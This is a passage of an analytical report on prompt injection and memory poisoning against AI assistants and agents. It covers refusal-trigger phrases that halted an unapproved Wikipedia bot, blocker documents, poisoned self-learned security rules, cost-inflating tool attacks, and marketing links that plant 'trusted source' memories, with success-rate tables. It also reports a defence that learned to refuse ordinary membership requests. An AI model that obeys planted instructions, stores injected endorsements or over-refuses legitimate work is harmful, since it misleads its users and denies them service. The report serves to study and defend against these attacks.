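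Attacks on commercial models were much less successful, with success rates of about 16% to 53% on GPT-3.5 and 12% to 16% on GPT-4o. Phrases optimised for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests when the researchers tried them on GPT-4o. These models all predate 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the filters companies use now. An average across systems would be misleading, because the same idea almost completely disabled one system but was only an irritation to users of another.

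Greater caution sometimes made a system easier to block. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard, and Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an established safety benchmark were easier to jam. But GPT-4o was harder to block than GPT-3.5, so a safer model is not necessarily easier to block. Safety tests that count only missed dangers would not show how easily a system can be blocked.

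The template attack requires the attacker to change a file on the victim's computer, either through a software flaw or by persuading the victim to install a hostile template. Someone who can do that could often do something worse, but Zhang and colleagues argue that their method is stealthier than shutting down the app. A missing or damaged file usually produces an error that points to the file, while a refusal appears to come from the provider, so the user may complain to the provider or keep rewording the question. The researchers advise anyone who sees many rejected requests to inspect the whole path from the app to the model, including the configuration files.

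### Text that stops every later turn

The software resends the earlier conversation with each message, so a text that caused one refusal can cause the next. Anthropic's developer guidance, *Handle streaming refusals*, warns that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". The developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history.

Until 2026, anyone could cause such a refusal with a test phrase that Anthropic had published. The phrase was meant to let developers check how their apps handled a refusal without writing something objectionable. Frichette explained in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that it worked wherever Claude read it, including in web pages, support tickets, log files and shared chats. He considered this a risk in how developers connected Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. He reports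 that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had changed the behaviour and the phrase no longer worked.

Before then, some people used the phrase to keep Claude away. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr described adding it to every page of his site because he was tired of AI-generated spam. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the app paused the chat and showed a message that safety filters had flagged it. He expected the change to take a few days to take full effect, since Claude often read a stored copy of a page.

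The best-documented outage happened on Wikipedia in March 2026. An agent built on Claude had been creating and editing articles as TomWikiAssist, without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a human editor posted the phrase and the agent fell silent. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* also reports that an editor used a Claude "killswitch".

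The agent later described what happened on its operator's side in *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026). By its account, the phrase was on the agent's talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped without an error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. The operator therefore removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing.

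By then the phrase was both on the talk page and in the agent's saved context, where earlier runs had copied it. Removing the Wikipedia task presumably stopped the agent from fetching new copies but left the saved one, which the agent sent to Claude again in each run. The operator fixed the problem by filtering the phrase out of incoming text and clearing the saved context. Finding the cause took twelve hours, according to clawtom's post, which is the only source for that figure. Consistent with this repair, the phrase had no effect when an editor tried it again about a week later, and The Wikipedian reports that the operator had changed the code in between.

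The editor had good reason to stop an unapproved bot from editing Wikipedia, but the agent's sessions kept failing after it had no Wikipedia work left. A site owner can reasonably refuse to serve an agent, but a page that also disables the agent's other tasks goes beyond controlling access to the site.

Anthropic's change removed a convenient trigger, but ordinary safety filters can still stop a conversation, and Anthropic's current guidance tells developers to reset the context when this happens. An independent page by yurukusa, *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), collects complaints from programmers who say that one mistaken block stopped every later message in their session. No attacker was involved. The complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they fit the mechanism Anthropic describes.

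A block in an ordinary chat is easy to fix. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* suggests editing the message or switching to another model for the rest of the conversation, and a new chat would normally not contain the text that triggered the block. A block becomes persistent in the stricter sense only when that text is loaded again automatically, such as from a project file, a page that the agent checks every day, or a history that the software saves and replays.

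### A defence that learned to refuse

Some experimental defences generate their own security rules from past attacks. This gives an attacker an indirect way to disable a feature, because the defence may respond to a real attack with a rule that is too broad. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested this on SED, a defence that stores such rules in memory and applies them to later tasks.

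The test agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, and the agent followed it by adding an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged the episode harmful and wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule should have rejected membership changes that came from untrusted content, but it often treated membership changes in general as dangerous. The agent then refused when its own user asked it to invite a colleague.

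Before the attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate invitation and membership tasks, five in each of ten runs. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%). In a second batch of ten runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both batches every poisoned run failed at least one task. The agent still completed every unrelated Slack task. The defence still blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts, so it would have earned a perfect score on a conventional security test.

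The bad rule stayed in memory. As the agent handled harmless tasks, its success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but it still had trouble adding several people at once. Repeating the attack did not broaden the rule, so the attacker had nothing to gain from a second attempt.

The attack works only if the agent follows the first injection, since otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also resisted the injections in its tests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was susceptible, and poisoned rules cut its success to 44% on the two tasks that it otherwise completed reliably. The study tested current models, so it is more relevant than the older experiments on filters and documents. But it covers only one experimental defence and one kind of task, and provides no direct evidence about commercial assistants.

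The researchers reduced the damage by showing SED a legitimate example next to the attack, and by testing each new rule on harmless requests before saving it. With Nemotron, the first method raised success from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. Neither restored it fully, partly because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule clearly allowed it.

SED also made the same mistake without an attacker. It sometimes classed harmless but sensitive actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as attacks, which could produce another restrictive rule. An overly strict rule in a system like this therefore does not necessarily mean that someone planted it. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often SED made this mistake without an attacker.

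### Slower and more expensive

An attacker can also make an assistant more expensive to run without disabling any of its features. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes "persistent context amplification", in which an attacker adds redundant or misleading text to a tool's output. The text stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again at each later step. If the attacker adds k tokens and the agent takes n more steps, the extra input is n × k tokens. For example, adding 5,000 tokens before 40 more steps makes the owner pay for 200,000 extra input tokens.

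Other attacks make the agent do more work. OverThink, which *Clawdrain* (2026) summarises, places difficult decoy problems in documents that the model retrieves. The model works on these problems in its hidden reasoning but still gives the user a correct answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) applies a similar idea to tools that agents use through MCP. A hostile tool leads the agent through a long chain of unnecessary calls before it returns the right result.

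These attacks are hard to notice because the assistant still answers correctly. The user sees a slow assistant or a larger bill, both of which have many innocent explanations. If the account has a usage limit, the attack could also use up the allowance early, leaving the user with no access until the limit resets.

Most of this work concerns a single task, and the waste ends with the task unless its source remains. A hostile add-on is a lasting source because the agent loads its instructions whenever it uses the add-on. *Clawdrain* examines this route in OpenClaw and notes that earlier studies offered little evidence about it from deployed agents. Quiet degradation is therefore a plausible form of persistent denial of service, but there is less evidence that it persists than there is for a planted memory or a learned rule.

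| Case | What remained in place | What the victim lost | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red: maintenance notice | False preference in ChatGPT's memory | Every answer | One demonstration in 2024 | Delete the memory |
| Shafran and colleagues: blocker documents | One document in a shared store | The answer to one question | 28–73% of questions with optimised documents; pre-2025 models | Remove the document |
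| Suo and colleagues: documents that trigger refusals | One document for each question or group of questions | The answers to those questions | About 25–97% with one document for each question; pre-2025 models | Remove the documents |
| Zhang and colleagues: altered template | A short phrase in a configuration file | Most requests, on the weakest filters | Over 97% on Llama Guard 3, 12–16% on GPT-4o; pre-2025 models | Restore the file |
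| clawtom: refusal phrase | A talk page and the agent's saved context | Scheduled sessions | One real outage in March 2026 | Filter the phrase and clear the context |
| Noor and Jiang: learned rule | An overly broad security rule | Invitations and membership changes | Success fell from 100% to 36% and 52% in two batches | Narrow or remove the rule |
| *Beyond Max Tokens*: costly tool calls | A hostile tool | Time and money | Experiments with correct final answers | Remove the tool |

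### How serious is a disabled assistant?

People notice quickly when an assistant refuses everything, but they may take much longer to find out why. TomWikiAssist's operator reportedly spent twelve hours looking for the cause, even with logs and the ability to change the agent's code. Most ChatGPT users have no logs and can't change the code, so they have to think of checking their saved memories.

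Developers can miss the problem for a different reason. Anthropic warns that a refusal reaches their software as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. The system also lists refused requests as successful when developers submit them in bulk. Developers have to count refusals separately to detect this kind of outage.

Losing an assistant for a day is usually only an annoyance for someone who has other ways to get an answer, so Google's low rewards for cross-user denial of service are easy to defend in that case. The total harm also depends on how long the planted text stays in effect, and a maintenance notice that appears in every chat will probably not last as long as a subtle bias.

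The harm grows when other work depends on the assistant. Frichette's examples are software that sorts support tickets and software that reviews code, either of which an attacker could halt at will. Work piles up if the surrounding program waits for an answer, and unreviewed code may go through if the program takes a missing answer to mean that nothing was wrong. He also points out that users might trigger refusals in their own sessions to stop a compliance bot from checking them. In that case, the user is attacking the company that runs the bot.

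An assistant that withholds one answer can do more harm than one that stops answering altogether. A lawyer whose research assistant stops working will use another tool. But if the assistant works normally except that it claims to have no information on one question, the lawyer may believe it and miss an important document. Shafran and colleagues list legal review and regulatory compliance among the settings where someone might want to hide facts this way.

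There is no confirmed case of an attacker using a planted memory, a blocker document or an altered template to disable an ordinary person's assistant. The Wikipedia outage was real, but the target was an unapproved bot and the editor was trying to protect the site. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that malware authors have put refusal-triggering text in real spyware, apparently to disrupt AI tools that scan files. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because someone whose assistant claimed to be under maintenance might delete the memory or give up on the product without learning of the attack.

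## Controlled experiments: how often planted memories are stored and used

To find out how often an attack works, researchers repeat it hundreds or thousands of times on assistants they run themselves. Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. The researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and put the attacker's text in the material.
2. When the session ends, they inspect the memory store. Agents often reword what they save, so a second model usually judges whether any entry keeps the attacker's meaning.
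3. They start a new session without the original document, so that only the memory can carry the attack.
4. They ask a question or set a task, and check whether the answer or action follows the planted entry.

The write rate, measured in step 2, is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the attacker's content. The activation rate, measured in step 4, is the share of later tests in which that content changes what the agent does.

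### When to multiply the two rates

The chance that the whole attack works is

P(stored and activated) = P(stored) × P(activated | stored)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 100 attempts leave 50 entries in memory, and 30 of those entries later change an answer. The write rate is 50%. If the study divides the 30 by the 50 stored entries, its activation rate is 60%, and multiplying the two rates gives the correct 30%.

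But a study may divide the 30 activations by all 100 attempts. The resulting 30% activation rate is already the success rate of the whole attack. Multiplying it by the 50% write rate would count the failed writes twice and give 15%.

Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* reports that GhostWriter, an attack from New Mexico State University, had a write rate of roughly 98% and an activation rate of around 60%. The whole attack therefore works about 59% of the time if the activation rate counts only successful writes, or about 60% if it counts all attempts. Confusing the two makes little difference here because almost every write succeeds.

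Some experiments divide activation into retrieval (the entry gets back into the model's context) and use (the model acts on it). The overall success rate is then the product of the storage, retrieval and use rates, where the retrieval rate must count only stored entries and the use rate only retrieved ones.

### Poisoning a memory that many users share

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack, which is designed for agents whose users all share one memory. It does not need a hidden document. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions and read the answers but cannot edit the memory directly or change anyone else's questions.

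These agents save each question with the reasoning that answered it. When a similar question comes in, the agent retrieves the three to five closest records and imitates them. MINJA fills the memory with bad examples.

In the medical version, the attacker wants the agent to open patient B's record whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false reason for looking under patient B. The agent accepts the reason and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the false reason each time, and the agent keeps looking under patient B because it imitates its own earlier records. The memory then holds ordinary-looking questions about patient A, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve these records.

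The researchers attacked a medical records agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They tested six combinations of agent, model and data, with nine victim-target pairs in each, for a total of 720 attack questions and 1,260 later test questions. The write rate averaged 98.2% and the activation rate averaged 76.8%. Activation ranged from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

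Dong and colleagues ran the later tests whether or not every write had succeeded, so the 76.8% covers the whole attack, including any failed writes. The write rate is also less surprising given that the attacker was an authorized user talking directly to the agent, and that the medical and multiple-choice agents saved every exchange without checking it.

The attack applies to an assistant that a hospital or company shares among its staff, but not to a personal assistant with a separate memory for each account. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack an account. However, the attacker may then be able to edit its memories by hand.

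In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions in which the memories contained few legitimate records. They repeated the medical attack on GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings.

With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama. When the researchers put six harmless records in the memory before attacking (four general health queries and two about the victim), the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

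The agent could retrieve only three records at a time, and the correct ones about patient A now competed with the poisoned ones for those places. When the researchers let it retrieve ten, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Llama had kept storing the poisoned records almost every time, even when it never acted on them, so measuring only writes would not have shown the improvement.

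The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Sunil and colleagues sent only two attack questions before each test, compared with MINJA's 15 for each pair of patients, though sending four made no significant difference. Their agent compared questions letter by letter instead of by meaning. On Llama, they also let records from earlier trials build up, which they had not done in the comparison with an empty memory, so two things changed at once. Some of the percentages, including 6.67%, are impossible with exactly 50 trials, so the number of trials behind them is unclear.

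MINJA also started its medical agent with four harmless records in memory and mixed 50 harmless questions, none about the victim, in with the attack. A separate test raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100. Activation fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database, but stayed above 80% on the other and hardly changed for the shopping agent. MINJA suggests that the drop occurred because questions in the first database were short and so alike that the search had trouble telling patients apart.

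Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital system with millions of records to be very hard to attack this way, but that doesn't follow from the number of records alone. Records about other patients offer little protection if the search reliably picks out those about patient A, and an attacker could choose a patient with few records.

### Poisoning a memory through a document

In most attacks on personal assistants, the attacker has much less access. In *Hidden in Memory*, where Pulipaka and colleagues reported the 99.8% write rate for GPT-5.5, the attacker controls only a document that the user shares. The attacker cannot see the memory and takes no part in later chats.

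The researchers used one model to propose wordings for the attack and another to explain why some attempts failed. They kept the wordings that worked best and reused them with many documents and false memories. The write test had 700 pairs, each made up of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs the goal was to change the assistant's answers, and in the other 200 it was to change the assistant's actions, such as where it sends files.

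For the later sessions, the researchers placed successfully planted memories among harmless ones and tested 400 goals. They ran these sessions separately from the write test because some models stored too few entries to give reliable results. The table gives the write rates when the model managed its own memory, and the share of later sessions in which it acted on an entry it had retrieved. All the later sessions in the table concerned a topic related to the entry.

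| Model | Stored: change answers | Stored: change actions | Used after retrieval: answers | Used after retrieval: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

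Each figure for use has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points, so only the larger differences between models are informative. The two GPT models stored nearly every planted memory, but these memories changed their answers less often than those of most other models. Claude rarely stored an instruction about actions, yet followed 60% of those it retrieved. The ability to refuse to save an entry therefore seems to be separate from the ability to refuse to follow it.

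The topic of the later chat mattered more than the model. A separate model that selected memories retrieved the planted entry 90–98% of the time when the topic was related to it and 3–18% of the time when it was not. The researchers describe ChatGPT as placing all memories in the context, which would guarantee retrieval and leave uncertain only whether the model uses the entry.

Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related sessions and at most 1% of unrelated ones when the goal was to change answers. When the goal was to change actions, it succeeded in 3–66% of related sessions and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

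Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that such attacks usually work on the products too, not that Claude's website would accept 96% of all attempts. They report no live test of Gemini.

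The write rate depends largely on how elaborate the attack is. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude. On the other three models, it still planted 62–79% of the memories meant to change answers.

The write rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything in a setup modelled on ChatGPT but less when the researchers gave it the document and memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini. A company could therefore lower the write rate in its product without retraining the model.

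Dash and colleagues tested the software's influence more cleanly by running two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In 3,240 test cases, they hid attacks in places such as files, web pages, emails, calendars and Slack messages. Hermes stored the attacker's content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. In a later session on a related topic, 64.7% of Hermes's stored entries changed its behaviour, compared with 17.4% of OpenClaw's.

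The later rates count only stored entries, so the rates can be multiplied. Doing this for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a success rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded about eight times as often on Hermes, even though both agents used the same model. Hermes saves information more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more chances to get something stored. It also loads its memory automatically, which retrieves stored entries more reliably than OpenClaw's searches do.

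The write rate alone was also a misleading measure of which attacks worked best on OpenClaw. An instruction that waited for the user's next reply was stored in memory 68% of the time, compared with 18% for a plain command to remember something. But OpenClaw later acted on only 14% of the entries from the delayed instruction, compared with 44% of those from the plain command. Counting both steps, the two attacks succeeded almost equally often, at about 9% and 8%.

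OpenClaw saved to memory 8% of the false statements that contained no command, and Hermes saved 65%. A cautious rule about what to save can therefore stop many attacks that a search for suspicious instructions would miss.

Dash and colleagues tested only one model. In their email, Slack and web cases, they also gave the agent the attacker's text, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. Real messages carry no such label, so an agent might trust them more, but in normal use it might never open them.

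### What happens over many sessions

Testing whether an attack fades requires more than one later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker added text to the result of one tool call, usually in the first session, and then did nothing more.

The researchers compared five open-source memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work:

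| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the attack | Later tasks in which it retrieved the attack | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM: linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti: a graph of facts | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta: layered memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
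| Memora: linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems stored the attack almost every time, yet it affected 8% to 21% of later tasks. In one Graphiti run, the memory held the attacker's text word for word, but a search returned only short facts that left out the instruction.

The retrieval and effect columns cover all later tasks, including those in runs where the system had stored nothing, so multiplying them by the write rate would be a mistake. A-MEM, for example, retrieved the attack in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent obeyed in 23.4% of those, which gives the 21.0% effect rate in the table.

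For the last column, another model rewrote the attack to suit each memory system. This helped most against Letta, where retrieval rose only slightly but the rate at which the agent obeyed what it retrieved rose from 24% to 64%.

When an agent acted on the planted text, the memory system sometimes saved a record of that action that also contained the attack. All five systems produced such copies, so deleting the original entry might leave the copies in place.

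The attack gradually lost influence in four of the five systems over longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work. Letta was the exception, probably because it supplies part of its memory in every session. When the researchers first loaded the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, the share of later tasks affected fell to at most 5.3%, and to zero in Letta.

This finding agrees with the critique of MINJA that existing memories compete with a planted one, and it comes from tests with newer models and many more trials. But an attack with a low success rate per task can still affect many people. With Memora, the attack changed only 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

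An agent that ignores an attack at first may still obey it later. After the refinement, Mem0's agent did what the attacker wanted in 10% of runs during the original session and in 40% at some later point. The figures for A-MEM were 19% and 71%.

A study from the University of Calgary found the same kind of delay. One of its researchers describes it in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The team examined 2,614 simulated sequences of steps under four kinds of attack (chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift). Checks of individual steps could miss slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

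If a planted note says that a certain person's requests already have approval, the agent can complete many unrelated tasks correctly, and no single step looks wrong until that person asks for something. The article gives no success rates and names no models or memory systems, so it is evidence that delayed effects occur, but not of how often.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Attacker's access | Models and memory | Trials | Write rate | Later effect |
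|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary user of a shared memory | GPT-4 and GPT-4o; saved examples | 720 attack questions, 1,260 tests | 98.2% | 76.8% of all tests |
| Sunil and colleagues | Ordinary user of a shared memory | GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B; six earlier records | 50 wordings, one pair of patients | 27% and almost 100% | 6.67% and 0% of tests |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One document | Six models from spring 2026; memory run by the model | 700 write tests, 400 later sessions | 6.5–99.8% | 42–89% of related sessions after retrieval |
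| Dash and colleagues | Text in outside material | gpt-oss-120b; Hermes and OpenClaw | 3,240 cases | 66.7% and 34.3% | 64.7% and 17.4% of stored entries |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | GPT-5.6 Luna; five memory systems | 93 of 155 task sequences | 61–99% | 8–21% of all later tasks, before refinement |

Some of the disagreement arises because four of these papers report an "attack success rate" (ASR) but define it in three different ways. Dash and colleagues use it to mean the write rate. Dong and colleagues and Sunil and colleagues use it to mean the share of later test questions that go wrong. Yang and colleagues use it to mean the share of runs in which the agent obeys immediately, before memory plays any part. ASR figures that measure different things can't be compared to determine which system is safer.

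The word "injection" is no more reliable. Sunil and colleagues report a 27% injection rate on GPT-4o-mini, but they explain that the agent was less likely to select the poisoned records for its context, which sounds like a retrieval rate.

Most of the remaining differences are real. Write rates are highest when the attacker speaks as a user or has tuned the text to the system, and when the product saves whole conversations. *MemPoison* (2026), a separate benchmark, found that memories stored as intact blocks of text were the most vulnerable, while splitting information into separate facts weakened the attack. Mem0's lower write rate fits this pattern.

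Activation depends more on the later task. The agent is more likely to retrieve a planted entry when the question is close to it, and less likely when memory is full of relevant, accurate records. Activation also depends on whether the agent can check the facts elsewhere. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting memories, but the agent often saw the false value and still gave the true one from its tool. An agent has no such source for most personal preferences, so a false brand preference is harder to correct than a false account balance.

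The tests by Pulipaka and colleagues most closely match a personal assistant that reads outside documents, as long as the user returns to the topic the attacker chose. The *MemoryDojo* rates are a better guide to an ordinary mix of tasks. Neither study included a real person who might notice a "Memory updated" message, become suspicious of an answer and delete the entry.

### How many sessions one entry can affect

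A hidden bias could affect more sessions than a complete refusal because it lasts longer. The calculation below illustrates this with assumed values, not experimental measurements.

Let w be the write rate and a the activation rate per session, given that the entry is in memory. Let d be the chance in each session that the user finds the entry and removes it. If d stays the same, a stored entry lasts for 1/d sessions on average, counting the one in which the user removes it. The expected number of affected sessions for each attempted attack is therefore

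w × a / d

| Assumed case | w | a | d | Expected affected sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden manipulation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 10.8 |
| Total refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.8 |

The refusal affects every session, but the user has a 50% chance of fixing it in each one. The hidden manipulation affects a smaller share of sessions but six times as many in total, because the user takes 20 sessions on average to find it.

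The formula assumes that sessions are independent, that a and d never change, and that the user is equally likely to find the entry whether or not it affects the session. The last assumption is doubtful, since strange answers prompt people to look. Suppose instead that the user can discover the manipulation only when it affects an answer, with a 5% chance each time. The expected number of affected sessions is then 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, whatever the activation rate. An entry that activates less often also gives the user fewer chances to discover it, so it affects the same number of sessions on average, but over a longer period.

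The result also depends heavily on how many chats are related to the planted memory. An activation rate of 0.6 is plausible for related chats, but most chats may concern something else. If only one session in ten is related and the entry has no effect on the others, the overall activation rate a falls to 0.06. The hidden manipulation then affects about 1.1 sessions, so the total refusal, which affects 1.8, is worse.

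Differences between users have the opposite effect and raise the expected number of affected sessions. Suppose half of all users have a 9% chance of finding the entry in each session and the other half have a 1% chance. The average chance is still 5%, but the expected number of affected sessions rises from 10.8 to 30, because users with a 1% chance tend to keep the entry much longer.

In practice, few entries would remain equally active for that long. The *MemoryDojo* results suggest that *a* usually falls as new memories accumulate, and users may also change products or stop using the assistant. Over the first ten sessions, the original assumptions give 4.3 affected sessions for the hidden manipulation and 1.8 for the refusal. The formula also leaves out repairs by the provider and copies that survive deletion.

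Its largest omission is the harm done in each session. With the original values, the two attacks do equal damage if one manipulated answer harms the user a sixth as much as one session of refusal. A planted preference that adds a brand of coffee to a shopping list probably does less harm than that, while one that sends a single payment to the wrong account could do more harm than weeks without an assistant.

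## Observation in the field: companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence that anyone outside research is trying to plant memories in AI assistants comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft described ordinary businesses that were trying to make assistants remember them as trustworthy, a practice it called "AI recommendation poisoning".

### A button with a second request

Many assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. When someone opens the link, the text after a marker such as "?q=" goes into the message box as though they had typed it. A "Summarise with AI" button is often a link of this kind, which saves the reader from copying the page into an assistant.

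The links that Microsoft found contained a prompt with instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or the leading authority on some subject. The reader got the expected summary, but if the assistant also followed the second instruction, it saved an endorsement that the reader had never given.

Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshot, which shows an article with ten productivity tips and a purple button. After someone clicked the button, the assistant's memories listed the site as a trusted source for future recommendations. Hovering over the button displayed the full web address, including the prompt. A careful reader could have spotted the second request there, but most people probably don't read a long address before clicking.

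### What Microsoft counted

During a 60-day review of AI-related web addresses in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The post's summary puts the number of prompts at "over 50" and the number of industries at 14. The industries included finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. One company's domain was easy to confuse with that of a well-known website, and another company sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy, including product features and selling points.

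The figure of 50 counts different wordings, so a company that emailed the same prompt to a million customers would add only one to the total. Microsoft also doesn't say how many addresses it reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share of them tried to change a memory. Email is also a poor place to look for buttons on websites, because a button's link appears there only if someone emails it. The count shows that companies in many industries had the same idea, but not how often users encounter these prompts.

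The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, inflates the number of companies responsible to over 50, apparently by confusing prompts with companies.

Microsoft lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and says it saw attempts against several assistants, but it doesn't break the attempts down by assistant. Its search queries for security teams also cover links to Gemini.

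Microsoft confirmed a stored memory only in its own demonstration. It doesn't report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved the endorsement or whether any later answer changed. One of its queries can identify users who clicked such a link, but a click wouldn't prove that the assistant had saved anything. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot, but that finding covers only its own product.

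The post's accounts of harm are all hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks earlier. In another, a small business loses its reserves in cryptocurrency.

Experiments make such effects plausible but do not show that they have happened. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that planted text in memory files could steer agents on brands, though success varied a lot between models. Sometimes a model refused the instruction but left it in the file, where a weaker model might later follow it.

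The companies also have an advantage in choosing targets. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories rarely came back unless the later chat was on a related topic. Someone who clicks a button on a cryptocurrency blog is fairly likely to ask an assistant about cryptocurrency again.

### Why this differs from a hidden email

When a user clicks a link with a pre-filled prompt, the assistant receives the prompt as the user's own message, whereas an instruction hidden in an email is a stranger's text.

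The company behind the link is also easy to identify, because a planted recommendation is useless unless it names the product. Microsoft says every case involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. These companies have customers and reputations to lose, which gives critics some leverage that they don't have over ordinary attackers, who try to stay anonymous.

The commercial aim also changes the likely harm. The companies wanted future recommendations, and none of Microsoft's examples includes an instruction to leak data or run a tool. A slight preference for one invoicing service does little harm to one user, but the same preference in medical or financial advice could be serious, and Microsoft found prompts from both fields. Another risk may be unintended. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that treats the whole site as trusted might give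 extra weight to strangers' posts there.

### A product that marketers can buy

Microsoft traced the links to free tools that website owners can install. One was CiteMET, a package of ready-made code that its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* names a second, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links on a web page. Shared tools probably explain why prompts from unrelated companies looked so similar.

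Seatext's *Conversational Search Optimization* goes further, promising that ChatGPT will save a client's selling points in a visitor's permanent memory and later recommend the client first. Another Seatext page describes a "memory injection" request that goes to ChatGPT when a visitor moves to close the page. If that worked, the visitor would not have to click a summary button. The request would have to go through the visitor's logged-in browser, like the forged request that LayerX reported, because a request from Seatext's own server would not reach the visitor's account. The pages are good evidence that Seatext is selling planted memories, but they do little to show that customers get any.

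In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) compared planting recommendations to search-engine optimisation, which aims to make websites rank higher in search results, and predicted that the practice would be "big business".

### Bookmark or manipulation?

Marketers have a reasonable defence. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, argues that most of these buttons open a visible prompt that users can edit or ignore. He considers this closer to bookmarking a site than to prompt injection. The memory belongs to one user, who can delete it, and it doesn't change the model or anyone else's answers. Markee condemns hidden instructions that tell an assistant to favour a site, and agrees that they are deceptive.

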